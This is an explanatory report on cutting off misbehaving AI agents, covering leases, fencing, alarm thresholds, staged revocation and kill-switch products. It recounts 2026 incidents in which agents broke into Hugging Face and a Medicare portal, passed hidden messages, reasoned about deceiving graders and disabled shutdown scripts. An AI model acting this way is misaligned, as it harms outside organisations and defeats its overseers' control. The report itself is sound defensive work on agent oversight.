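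A health test can also protect the wrong agent. At 01:00, A would pass any such test because it responds, renews its lease and posts entries. A broker that protects healthy holders would therefore protect A from B, and a grace period would protect it for longer.

The operator needs a way to overrule the lease. In *LeaseGuard* this is a signed approval that names the account, the task, the operation and the resource, expires after a set time and is meant to work only once. Broad administrator rights on the machine are not enough to overrule the lease. The approval must come from somebody outside the model's control, or A could approve its own takeover of B's work. The prototype keeps its list of used approvals in memory, and *LeaseGuard* did not test whether an approval could be reused after a restart.

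### Reservations for laboratory instruments

*LAP* builds reservations into the protocol because a laboratory instrument can usually run only one experiment at a time. An agent requests an instrument for a set period and receives a token that records the resource, the holder, the expiry time and a number that increases with every grant. If the agent submits a task after its reservation has expired and the instrument has passed to someone else, the instrument's software detects the old number and rejects the task.

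An exclusive lease lets one agent change the state of the instrument, and a shared lease lets several agents read its status and measurements. An agent cannot get an exclusive lease while anyone holds a shared one, or a shared lease while anyone holds an exclusive one.

A lease can also include a spending limit. The instrument's software adds up the cost of every task under the lease and must refuse a task that would exceed the limit. This helps when an agent is stuck in a loop, because each experiment may be safe and affordable but together they may cost too much. A similar limit on A's reservation would have capped the refunds even before anybody noticed they were wrong.

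Emergency stop ignores reservations so that a lock never prevents somebody from halting a dangerous machine. Any authenticated party with a valid lease or credential for the instrument can use it, even if that credential was issued for something else. A misbehaving agent with a minor credential could therefore halt another agent's experiment, and the protocol marks a task stopped this way as failed. That risk is acceptable for an instrument that can injure people, but probably not for a ledger, since anyone with read access could then interrupt the month's accounts.

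*LAP* is a design on paper. Its developers have not implemented it, and they support its benefits with argument, without experimental evidence.

### Agents that never release a reservation

Expiry frees a resource when its holder crashes, but not when the holder keeps renewing its lease. A could finish its work on the ledger and, through a fault or on purpose, keep renewing its lease every few minutes, leaving B to wait indefinitely. The shared leases in *LAP* carry a similar risk, because one agent that keeps renewing permission to read would prevent every other agent from making changes.

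The simplest protection is a limit on the total time a holder can keep a resource, however often it renews. With ten-minute leases and a one-hour limit, B would wait at most an hour. The limit must allow for the longest legitimate job, so it works badly when a few jobs take much longer than the rest.

The reservation service could instead require progress, renewing A's lease only if the ledger has accepted an entry from A since the last renewal. A stuck agent would then lose its lease, but a deceptive agent could keep its lease by posting trivial entries.

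*LAP* allows a laboratory's coordinating software to set quotas and to take an instrument back for more urgent work. It notifies the agent that loses the instrument and cancels that agent's running task. The notice helps a well-behaved agent reschedule, but the instrument must refuse further tasks from the former holder even if it ignores the notice.

Quotas should count everything an agent has reserved, because an agent can hoard by taking many resources even if it holds each one only briefly. Quotas also depend on each agent having its own identity and being unable to register more, since it would get a new quota with each one.

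### Timers that discard slow work

A short timer frees resources quickly but can also take them from an agent that is working properly. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a system in which agents edit shared documents. Before changing a document, an agent receives sole permission to write to it, and a timer starts (30 seconds by default). If the agent hasn't submitted its change by then, the system treats the agent as crashed, restores the last saved version and lets others write.

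In tests on slow cloud machines, where the model sometimes took more than 20 seconds to respond, the timer repeatedly ran out while the model was still generating a valid change. The system then discarded the change, and the agent had to fetch the document and start again. Parakhin gives no failure rate and offers only rules of thumb for setting the timer, because a better rule would require data on model response times. Those times vary with the provider's load, which the agent's operator cannot control.

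This problem is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. A program usually updates a file in a fraction of a second, so a 30-second timer leaves a wide margin. A model may need most of those 30 seconds to write a single reply, and one change may take several replies.

The software that runs the agent can renew the lease while a model call is in progress, so a slow reply doesn't look like a crash. It should stop renewing after a fixed time, or a call that never returns would hold the resource forever. The operator must also be able to stop the renewals.

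If a reservation's timer runs out too early, two agents can end up writing to the same ledger. Fencing prevents this by making the ledger refuse the slower agent's entries. The company then loses only that agent's unfinished work, so it can use shorter timers. It can also reduce the loss by storing the refused entries separately, so that a person or the new holder can check them and post the valid ones under the current reservation.

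## Deciding when to cut an agent off

Somebody has to decide that an agent should lose its access before anyone revokes a token or fences a ledger. In the billing example, the operator orders the cut-off at 01:03, three minutes after A sends its first false refund. In three cases that came to light in 2026, companies took between nine days and roughly three months to discover that their own agents were responsible.

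### Evidence from outside the agent

The payments service keeps a list of the refunds it accepted, and the customer database keeps a list of accounts. Agent A cannot edit either list. The operator can find the false refunds by comparing the two, and can trace them to A through the identity on each request.

When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, no single party has all the evidence. The systems' owner may have a record of what happened but not know whose agent did it. The company running the agent has a record of what the agent did but may not know that it harmed anyone.

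A model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, is less reliable evidence because the agent writes it. Reasoning that describes a break-in is a good reason to stop an agent, although harmless-looking reasoning doesn't clear it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI writes that its models reasoned openly about deceiving the programs that graded them. OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of chains of thought and says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that claim after it knew what to look for.

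### The Hugging Face breach

While taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym inside OpenAI's research systems, the agents looked for the answers on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's report and are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another in a shared software repository and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both around 26 May |
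| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the repository | An alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the repository until it failed | OpenAI found the administrator-level compromise, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the repository and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's tests continued |
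| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | The two companies connected their investigations |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the main model involved and its relatives |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process users' datasets. They also gained administrator access to one group of servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the intrusion. The company revoked the affected credentials, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the compromised machines.

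By then Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it still didn't know which model was behind them. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered the actions from logs in a code sandbox the agents had used, then matched them to Hugging Face's own records.

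OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the breach. The same outside account and the address of OpenAI's repository also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its own role by asking Hugging Face to withdraw credentials that no longer worked.

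OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked the test from running and eventually removed the repository from that research environment. An unreleased research model had driven most of the attack. By 23 July staff had reported that all workloads using that model's family were shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

OpenAI had evidence of misbehaviour from an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. The independent review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does not settle how OpenAI handled them. OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging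 Face* (2026), so the account of the June decision and the 19 July response comes mainly from OpenAI's own report.

### The Medicare portal

Another internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, and could read parts of the portal's program files and settings, list its files and create a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or kept its access.

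Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented the Medicare case. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the agency reported the case to Australia's national cyber security centre the same day.

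The agent had used no private account or password, so Services Australia had no credential to revoke and had to secure the portal instead. Its staff were working on this by 14 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the responsible minister also asked for the data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site.

### Breaches during Anthropic's evaluations

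Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, the earliest in April. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company providing the test environment, had left a connection open.

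In four of the six runs, the model broke into the same company, where it obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials taken from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a model got into a third company's web application, realised the target was real and stopped. The model in the first case had also recognised its target was real, but carried on.

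Anthropic identified the agents from its own transcripts. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and found all three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity. The package registry's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew about it.

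Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The distinction affects how Anthropic should prevent another case, but the organisations needed the access to end either way.

### Why noticing takes longer than revoking

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's earliest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known unauthorised access | 11 July | 19 June | April |
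| How the owner found out | Its own monitoring, by 16 July | OpenAI's email, on 11 September | Anthropic's notice, on 27 July at the earliest |
| When the company running the agent identified it | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July |
| Time from access to identification | 9 days | Up to 54 days | At least 85 days |

Withdrawing access was much faster. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, the day its responders found the compromised repository. Anthropic stopped its evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

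Much of the delay occurred because nobody was looking. Anthropic already had the transcripts but reviewed them on this scale only after OpenAI's disclosure. Some of the agents' requests to Hugging Face also carried real user credentials, so checking the credentials alone would not have stopped them. In the Medicare case, another four weeks passed between OpenAI recording the breach and sending its email.

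A company can shorten these delays by searching its agents' records routinely, without waiting for a scandal elsewhere. It also needs a contact at each outside service who responds at any hour. Because the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### Why most alarms are false

Routine searches for misbehaviour can produce mostly false alarms, because misbehaviour is rare and even a good detector makes mistakes. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are bad, and its detector catches 90 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. The detector would flag 9 bad runs and about 100 good ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

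The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which combines how common bad runs are with how often the detector flags each kind:

*P*(bad, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

An alarm still raises the probability that a run is bad from 0.1 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.01 per cent.

Catching more bad runs would barely improve the proportion of correct alarms. If the detector caught all 10, 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of good runs, without catching any more bad runs, 47 per cent would be correct.

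A second check can have a similar effect. If the company runs another detector of the same quality on the 109 flagged runs, it will flag about 8 bad runs and 1 good run, so 89 per cent of the runs flagged twice are bad. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. Two models reading the same transcript may both be misled by the same false statement. They are less likely to make the same mistake if one reads the transcript and the other reads the payments service's records.

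Real misbehaviour may be even rarer. If the detector in this example had checked Anthropic's 141,006 runs, it would have flagged about 1,410 good runs and five or six bad ones, so only about 0.4 per cent of its alarms would have been right.

### How sure the operator has to be

An alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being right may still justify a cut-off, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is misbehaving, *C* the loss caused by cutting off a healthy agent, and *L* the loss prevented by cutting off a misbehaving one.

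If the operator cuts the agent off, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the cut-off is a mistake only if the agent is healthy. If the operator leaves it running, the expected cost is *pL*. Cutting it off is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose each of A's false refunds is for $200. At 01:03, A's token has 42 minutes left, so at one refund every ten seconds A would send about $50,000 before the token expires. If wrongly stopping A would cost $500 in delayed work, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance that it is misbehaving is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1 per cent. An alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being right is well above that threshold.

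If the same figures applied to every run, the company would wrongly cut off about 100 healthy agents a day, which would cost roughly $50,000. It would also stop 9 bad runs and prevent $450,000 in losses. Most of its cut-offs would be mistakes, but the policy would still save about $400,000 a day.

*L* covers only what a cut-off can still prevent, so it excludes refunds that have already gone through and the few that will go through before the revocation takes effect. *C* includes any work that the cut-off leaves half finished. It should also include the effect on employees, who may start to work around a control that interrupts healthy agents a hundred times a day. For an agent that keeps a factory's cooling system running, *C* might also be $50,000, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent.

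*L* is often the hardest quantity to estimate, because an agent may be able to reach more than anyone realises. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were scanning its network and passing messages through the repository. The agents had gained administrator rights the day before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. If they had estimated the possible loss from what they could see in June, their figure would have been far too low. If a break-in could cost $5 million and a wrongful cut-off $500, the threshold falls to 0.01 per cent, and even an alarm with a 0.4 per cent chance of being right would justify a cut-off.

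### Removing access in stages

The operator can remove A's access in stages, starting with the ability to write, then the ability to read, then everything else. Each stage has its own cost and prevents its own share of the loss, so the same rule gives each stage a separate threshold. The figures below are invented and divide the earlier totals of $500 and $50,000 among the stages.

| Stage | Added cost if A is healthy | Added loss prevented if A is misbehaving | Threshold |
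|---|---|---|---|
| Block payments and ledger entries | $100 | $45,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| Block reading of customer records | $150 | $4,000 | 3.6 per cent |
| End A's process and suspend its identity | $250 | $1,000 | 20 per cent |

At 8 per cent, the operator should take the first two steps and wait for more evidence before taking the third. The expected cost is about $312, compared with $459 for immediate full exclusion. Blocking only the writing would cost about $505, because A could still misuse customer records.

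When an agent's access is revoked in stages, the order depends on which kind of access could do the most harm. For an agent with access to medical records, reading may do more harm than writing, so read access should be revoked first.

This calculation assumes that A cannot use its remaining access to regain what it has lost. If it could, the final stage might prevent a loss of $20,000 instead of $1,000. The threshold for that stage would then fall to about 1.2 per cent, so an 8 per cent alarm would justify full exclusion.

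In early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked some routes through the repository and restricted the requests agents could make, but left the repository available to new runs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Partial restrictions suit an agent that appears to be making an ordinary mistake, but once an agent has worked around one restriction, the operator should exclude it completely.

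### Automatic cut-off and human approval

Asking a person to approve each cut-off prevents some mistakes but gives a misbehaving agent more time. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether A is misbehaving, but needs *t* minutes, while a misbehaving A loses the company *r* dollars a minute. Waiting costs *prt* on average and avoids an expected (1 − *p*)*C* in wrongful cut-offs. It is worthwhile only if:

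*t* < (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pr*)

Agent A's false refunds would cost the operator $1,200 a minute, and cutting it off wrongly would cost $500. If an alarm means there is an 8 per cent chance that A is issuing false refunds, the operator should wait for a reviewer before cutting it off only if the answer will come within about four and a half minutes. That limit assumes the reviewer is always right. Real reviewers sometimes make mistakes, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

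An automatic, reversible hold avoids most of this conflict. The broker suspends A's write access as soon as the alarm sounds, and a person then decides whether to restore or revoke it. If a ten-minute hold costs $20 when A is healthy, its expected cost is about $18. Letting A continue during a ten-minute review would cost about $990. The advantage disappears if the hold interrupts work that A cannot safely resume.

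People can also wrongly leave an agent running, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered.

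A 30-minute limit would probably have helped on 19 July. If staff had received that day's alert at once and followed the new rule, they would have paused the tests by 12:33. They didn't begin stopping them until 17:37. In the meantime, agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from a cloud storage service. But 30 minutes would be too long for A, which could send $36,000 in that time.

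Automatic responses have their own risks. A faulty update to the detector could flag all 10,000 of a day's runs, and cutting them off would cost $5 million at $500 per run. An agent might also plant false evidence to get another agent cut off, so the trigger should rely on records agents cannot write to.

The company could limit the number of automatic cut-offs per day, but this could leave agents running when many of them really are misbehaving together. In the Hugging Face attack, which had about 700 participants, a limit of 300 would have left more than half running. It would be safer to keep blocking flagged agents' writes after the limit is reached, while a person decides whether the detector is wrong or the agents are misbehaving.

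When agents cooperate, the operator also has to decide whether to stop the whole group, because stopping one run leaves the others with any credentials and methods it has shared. OpenAI first stopped one kind of test and later shut down the research model behind most of the attack, along with related models. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. A wider stop disrupts more work if the suspicion is wrong, so the operator should decide in advance who may order one. OpenAI's new response plan will assign the authority to pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected organisations and approve restoration.

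## Carrying out the cut-off and restoring access

By 01:03 the operator has compared A's refunds with the customer database and is sure enough to cut A off completely. This requires changing the identity system, the payments service, the ledger, the customer database, the network and the machine that runs A. Nobody can make all these changes simultaneously, so A will keep some of its access for a while. The order of the changes determines what A can do in that time.

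### The order of the steps

1. Stop the issuing of new credentials. The operator suspends A's identity, and the issuer then refuses to renew its token or give it another. This comes first because A could otherwise replace whatever the later steps remove. It also gives A little warning, since A won't detect the change until it next requests a token.
2. Make the resources refuse A. The payments service and the customer database block A's identity, and the ledger raises the lowest reservation number it accepts. These refusals don't depend on news of a revocation reaching each service. They also cover tokens that the operator doesn't know about, provided the tokens carry A's identity.
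3. Revoke the live credentials. Some services have no block list and rely on the issuer's word. Because the issuer has stopped giving A tokens, the list of tokens to revoke can no longer grow.
4. Close the network routes. This catches services that nobody remembered to list. It follows the more precise steps because a network rule may also cut off B if the two agents share a machine, and it does nothing about a copy of A's token on another machine.
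5. Stop the process. A can now do little outside its own machine, so the operator has time to save the contents of its memory and to tell the scheduler not to restart it.
6. Replace shared secrets. Every legitimate user of a shared password or key needs the new one, which takes time. If the operator replaced it while A was still running, A might get the new one too.

The operator preserves evidence throughout, because several of these steps can destroy it.

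Revoking permissions comes before isolating machines in this order because an agent can use many tools and connected services, so isolating a single machine may not stop it. This point came up at a workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

A company can make the second step faster by having its services check one registry of approved agents. TechInformed reports that security agencies from several countries recommended this in May 2026, along with refusing any agent or key not in the registry. Deleting A's entry would then shut it out of every service that checks the registry, once that service's cached answer expires.

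### Killing the process first

Suppose the operator ends A's process at 01:03 and does nothing else. A scheduler that keeps the billing agent running detects that the process has stopped and starts a new copy 20 seconds later. The copy logs in under A's identity, which nobody has suspended, and receives a new 60-minute payment token. It reads the list of unfinished tasks and resumes the refunds at 01:04.

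If the operator doesn't notice until 01:10, the new copy sends about 36 refunds of $200 each, or about $7,200 in total. Its token lasts until about 02:03, whereas the original's would have expired at 01:45. The operator has also lost whatever was only in the first process's memory, which might have included the accounts A planned to pay next or the text that caused the fault.

### Revoking tokens that A can replace

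Now suppose the operator leaves the process running and starts by revoking A's payment token. The payments service stores the issuer's responses for up to 30 seconds.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 01:03:00 | The operator revokes the token |
| 01:03:30 | The payments service checks again with the issuer and refuses A's next refund |
| 01:03:31 | The software around A treats the refusal as an expired token and asks the issuer for another |
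| 01:03:32 | The issuer supplies a new 60-minute token |
| 01:03:40 | A's next refund goes through |

The issuer's record correctly shows the old token as revoked, but the revocation blocked only one refund, which A can send again. This can happen without any deception by A, because client software commonly renews a token when a service rejects it.

Even a short gap between the two steps matters. If the operator revokes A's tokens at 01:03:00 and suspends its identity at 01:03:05, neither step affects a token that A obtains in between. If the operator suspends the identity first, they can still revoke any token issued before the suspension. If the issuer has several servers, the operator should wait until all of them have applied the suspension before listing A's tokens, or repeat the revocation a minute later.

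### How agents respond to a refusal

A refusal usually reaches an agent as an error message in the result of a tool call. The software around the model may repeat the call automatically, since many errors are temporary. If the call keeps failing, the model may change its plan. A might try to credit the accounts through the ledger, or ask B to send the refunds. Either would be a reasonable response to an ordinary fault, so A could get around the cut-off without recognizing it.

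TechRadar cites reports that agents with harmless assignments, such as collecting data on Canadian divorces, exploited unknown software flaws or tried to slip commands into a database when they met an obstacle. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that in tests from May 2025, three OpenAI models sometimes disabled a script meant to shut them down.

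The error code a service returns can reduce retries. On the web, code 401 means that a request lacked valid credentials, and client software often responds by fetching a new token. Code 403 means that the service refuses the request and that repeating it with the same credentials won't help. A service that has blocked A should therefore return 403. It should also limit how often A can retry, so that the retries don't slow the service for B.

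Refused requests are also useful evidence. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests watching for repeated permission denials at a gateway, sudden jumps in call rates and unusually large data requests. If A starts requesting a service it has never used, that service is another route for the operator to check.

A can replan within seconds of its first refused request, so the operator should prepare all the orders in advance and send the first three together. A script can send them faster than three administrators working from separate screens.

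### When an emergency justifies another order

If harm is already under way, the operator should start with whichever control ends it soonest, then go back to the top of the list. For example, if the payments administrator can block A in ten seconds and the identity administrator is unavailable, the operator should have payments blocked first. A may still obtain new tokens, but the payments service will refuse them because they carry the blocked identity.

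When an agent is attacking another organisation, its operator cannot make the target refuse it, so the operator's first step is to close the agent's network routes. The operator may also have to stop more than one agent. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code. A stop that broad also covers agents nobody has identified yet, but the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than it needs to.

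It makes sense to stop the process first when the operator can't reach anything else in time, as when Yue ran to her computer to stop OpenClaw deleting her emails. If the operating system allows it, freezing the process is better than killing it, because a frozen process stops acting but keeps its memory. A scheduler that checks for regular replies may still replace the frozen process, so the operator should disable the scheduler too.

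Shared keys can also require the operator to change the order of steps. If A and B use the same key for the bank, the operator should disable it immediately, even though B must then wait for a new one.

In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to contain a leak after a contractor's personal GitHub account exposed administrator credentials for its cloud systems. According to *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense* (Bennet, 2026), the agency removed the repository from public view, kept a copy for investigators, took its development environment offline, reset the credentials and revoked the access of the person responsible. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows why the order of containment steps depends on the harm. Hiding the repository was urgent because anyone could copy the credentials while it was public.

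### The October 2026 guidance and preserving evidence

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and test such agents, but companies that use the agents can apply them too. The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people write AI.

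National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the central term, "SI control incident", means an agent has taken significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The agencies count an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker, for example through text planted in a document. A's refunds could therefore be a control incident if A was mistaken or deceptive, but not if an outsider had hijacked it. The operator takes the same steps in either case.

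Response practices include automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents, revoking the credentials they accessed and rebuilding compromised systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

The agencies recommend keeping the model, its environment and time-stamped, tamper-evident logs that include the actions controls rejected, all as evidence. They also recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking those facts with models from a different family. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't save the model itself, but it can save the exact version and settings, the agent's instructions, the conversation, each tool's results and a copy of the process's memory.

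That copy may contain A's payment token and customers' details, so the company must store it where no agent can read it. National Law Review advises companies to decide in advance how keeping such records fits with their privacy and data-deletion rules.

The guidance has drawn criticism for its focus on laboratories. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the monitoring practices cover the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but not identities and access tokens. A deployed agent acts through these identities and tokens, and the services that check them keep logs the agent doesn't write. The criticism comes from a security vendor, but it applies to A, because the payments service's log was the best evidence of the false refunds and a monitor on A's machine might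 have missed them.

### Which delay is worth shortening

Consider another invented agent, which makes 20 calls a minute. Its operator takes 6 minutes to detect that it is misbehaving and 4 minutes to decide to cut it off, and the cut-off takes 30 seconds to work. The number of calls that go through is the call rate multiplied by the total delay:

20 × (6 + 4 + 0.5) = 210

| Stage | Time | Calls that go through | Calls prevented by halving the time |
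|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 6 minutes | 120 | 60 |
| Deciding | 4 minutes | 80 | 40 |
| Taking effect | 30 seconds | 10 | 5 |

Some of the 210 calls may be harmless, but the operator has to check all of them afterwards.

Each minute saved at any stage prevents 20 calls, but the last stage, revocation, takes only half a minute. Even if revocation were instant, 200 calls would still go through. Replacing the four-minute decision with an automatic hold that starts within five seconds would prevent about 78 calls. This is often the easiest improvement because it requires a rule and a switch, not a better detector.

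Detection is the longest stage, but shortening it can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

OpenAI took far longer to get from detection to shutdown in September 2026, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected it and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but staff didn't stop the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped. An agent making 20 calls a minute would make about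 3,000 calls in that time.

How long a cut-off takes becomes important once the earlier stages are automatic. If a monitor detects the problem in five seconds and orders a hold at once, a 30-second cut-off accounts for most of the total delay. Speed also matters when many agents act together. If 700 agents each made 20 calls a minute, 7,000 calls would go through in 30 seconds. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

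### What current kill switches stop

After the September incident, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which cuts research jobs off from the models they use. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how it works. Each job registers and receives an identifier. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If somebody has ordered a stop, the software refuses the request, whatever the job does.

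OpenAI says an agent can make no further progress more than 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order to stop it. The delay comes from stored permissions, as with a payments service that stores an issuer's answers, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. The 35 seconds do not include the time taken to detect a problem and decide to stop the agent. A 35-second cut-off would have made little difference in September if staff had still spent two and a half hours unsure what to do. Letting the monitor order the stop itself may help more. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor can now do this.

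The Insider also reports that if Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it recovers. This safeguard already applied to research on the most advanced models when OpenAI announced the system, and other research was due to follow within days. OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. According to CIOL, OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

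Control Room cuts an agent off from its model but not from its tools. If A had written a script to send a refund every ten seconds, the script could keep sending them without any more output from the model, using a payment token that was still valid.

Commercial products cut off access at other points. CrowdStrike says its AI Kill Switch will stop an agent at the company's gateway and, soon, on the machine it runs on. It says the product will also prevent the agent from restarting on chosen machines and bar it from the company network. JetStream Security says its product, also called AI Kill Switch, withdraws one agent's permissions without affecting other agents, and the operator can restore them. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* repeats these claims from JetStream's announcement.

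NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform runs each agent in a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the platform can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave the sandbox. IT Brew describes NVIDIA's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, as hardware-level protection of this kind. Separate hardware should help if an agent takes over its machine's operating system, because that would not give the agent control of the quarantine.

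The last column of the table is an inference from where each control acts, not a test result.

| Tool | What it stops, according to its maker or press reports | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Model output for one job, within 35 seconds | The job's process, and any script it has started |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | Calls through the gateway, restarts on chosen machines, and access to the company network | Local activity until the control on the machine arrives, and copies outside the company network |
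| JetStream's AI Kill Switch | One agent's permissions | Work that services accepted earlier |
| Microsoft's Entra ID | A compromised application's access to Microsoft Graph, and new sign-ins if a separate policy blocks them | The process, and access to services that don't receive Microsoft's signals |
| NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform | An agent that tries to leave its sandbox | Work the agent has already passed to outside services |

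None of these would cancel A's payment due at 02:00 if the company's payments service had already accepted it. A company that buys one of them still has to work out which of the six steps it covers and arrange the rest itself.

### Who may order a cut-off

If an operator needs permission to cut off an agent at 1 a.m., getting it may take longer than the cut-off itself. Open Security Architecture, which publishes security designs, therefore recommends that a company's incident policy name in advance who may order containment, including a full shutdown.

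The authority needed to order a cut-off should depend on how much damage a wrong order could do. A monitor or any operator on duty could place a reversible hold on one agent, but only the person in charge of the incident could permanently exclude it. Only a named senior manager, or a deputy who is always reachable, could stop every agent. The policy should also set a default for when nobody decides, since the September run continued while staff were unsure whether to stop it.

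Products differ in whether a person must trigger the cut-off. TechRadar reports that an authorized administrator must trigger CrowdStrike's switch, and that the product records each action. Trust3 AI's switch can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level.

An agent that is part of purchased software also raises the question of whether the customer or the supplier should control the cut-off. The company can revoke the billing agent's permissions on its own systems, but only the model's provider can stop the model everywhere. Doing so would also cut off the provider's other customers, some of whom may rely on the model for critical services.

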